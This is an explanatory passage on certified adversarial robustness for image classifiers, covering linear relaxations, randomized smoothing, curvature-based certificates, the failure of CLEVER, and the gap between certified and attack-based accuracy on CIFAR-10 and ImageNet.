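For example, suppose an attacker can set s anywhere from −1 to 1, and a wrong logit rises by

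ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 0.5)

The true maximum is 0.5, at s = 0.5. The relaxation lets the first unit output 0.75 at that point while the second stays at zero, so its maximum is 0.75. If the wrong logit has to rise by 0.6 to change the label, the network is robust but the relaxation can't prove it. In a deep network, each layer passes its overestimates to the next, and the bounds can become useless.

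Developers can reduce this looseness by training the network to make the relaxed bound small. Wong and Kolter (2017) did this in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* for the MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues later verified. They used the relaxation to prove that perturbations within the limit of 0.1 could cause at most 5.8% of test images to be misclassified. The exact figure, 4.38%, lies between this bound and the 4.1% that PGD found.

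### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals by changing the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classify each copy, and return the most common answer. If the top class wins with probability at least p, which must exceed one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

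R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64.

The proof uses the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images. Because of this overlap, a small change to an image can change the share of noisy copies assigned to each class by only a limited amount, however irregular the network is. The proof uses only predicted labels, so masked gradients don't affect it.

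The developer has to estimate p by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, often 0.1%. Sampling also caps the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ at that error rate. More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to classify.

Randomized smoothing was the first method to give useful guarantees on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini et al., 2022) raised this to 71% by using a pretrained diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. The certificate covers the vote over noisy copies, not a single prediction by the original network.

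### Certificates based on slope and curvature

Singla and Feizi's certificate starts from a quadratic approximation, like a second-order attack, but adds a bound on its error. Let m be the correct logit's lead over a wrong one and G the length of that lead's gradient at the image. Suppose the curvature never exceeds K in any direction, at any point in the region. Moving a distance r can then lower the lead by at most Gr + ½Kr², so the prediction is safe for

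r < ( √(G² + 2Km) − G ) / K

With m and G both 1, the safe radius is 0.95 if K is 0.1 and 0.36 if K is 10. If masking reduced G to zero at the image while K stayed at 10, the radius would rise only from 0.36 to 0.45, because the slope could still grow quickly away from the image.

Singla and Feizi compute the curvature bound K from the network's weights and solve a convex problem that gives a tighter result than this formula. The method requires smooth activation functions, so it doesn't apply to ReLU networks, whose slope jumps at each kink. They penalised the curvature bound during training and certified 69.79% accuracy on MNIST with a two-layer network, 57.78% with three layers and 53.19% with four. The decline suggests that the bound loosens with depth.

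CLEVER failed because it replaced a proven bound with an estimate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng et al., 2018), which introduced CLEVER, starts from a sound result: if the predicted class leads by m, and that lead can't change faster than L per unit of distance, the prediction stays the same within a radius of m/L. Computing the largest slope L exactly is impractical for a large network, so CLEVER measures the gradient at random points near the image, keeps the largest value in each batch, and fits an extreme value distribution to those values to estimate the maximum.

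The estimate is reasonable only if the samples provide some information about the steepest slope. Suppose m is 1 and the slope is 0.5 nearly everywhere but reaches 5 in a narrow band. The guaranteed radius is 0.2, but samples that miss the band give an estimate of 2. Goodfellow's staircase is the extreme case, since nearly every sample has a gradient of zero. Weng and colleagues later proposed computing the gradients as if the staircase operation were smooth, much as Athalye and colleagues do when attacking a defense that uses such an operation. This works if the evaluator knows which operation causes the masking.

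### The gap between certified and attack-based accuracy

On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the leading network on RobustBench has 75.28% accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy at this limit is much lower. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, reached about 40% with a network whose output cannot change quickly as its input changes.

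The figures come from different networks, so the difference of about 35 points does not measure hidden adversarial examples. Training a network so that it can be certified usually lowers its accuracy, even on unaltered images. A general-purpose verifier applied to a large PGD-trained network may produce bounds so loose that they certify almost nothing, even if the network is as robust as it appears under AutoAttack. For such networks, researchers have a good upper bound on robust accuracy but no useful lower bound.

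Proofs also depend on assumptions about the computer's arithmetic. Most verifiers assume it is exact, but real hardware rounds results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used these rounding errors to construct adversarial examples for networks that had been verified as robust.

A certificate covers one norm and one radius, and an ℓ2 certificate guarantees a much smaller radius in ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of at least 8/255 × √3072, or 1.74, to cover every ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255. The ImageNet certificates at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantee an ℓ∞ radius of only about a third of one brightness level for a 224 by 224 colour image. Attack-based tests on ImageNet usually allow four levels, so even 71% certified accuracy in ℓ2 leaves nearly all of that perturbation set unproven.
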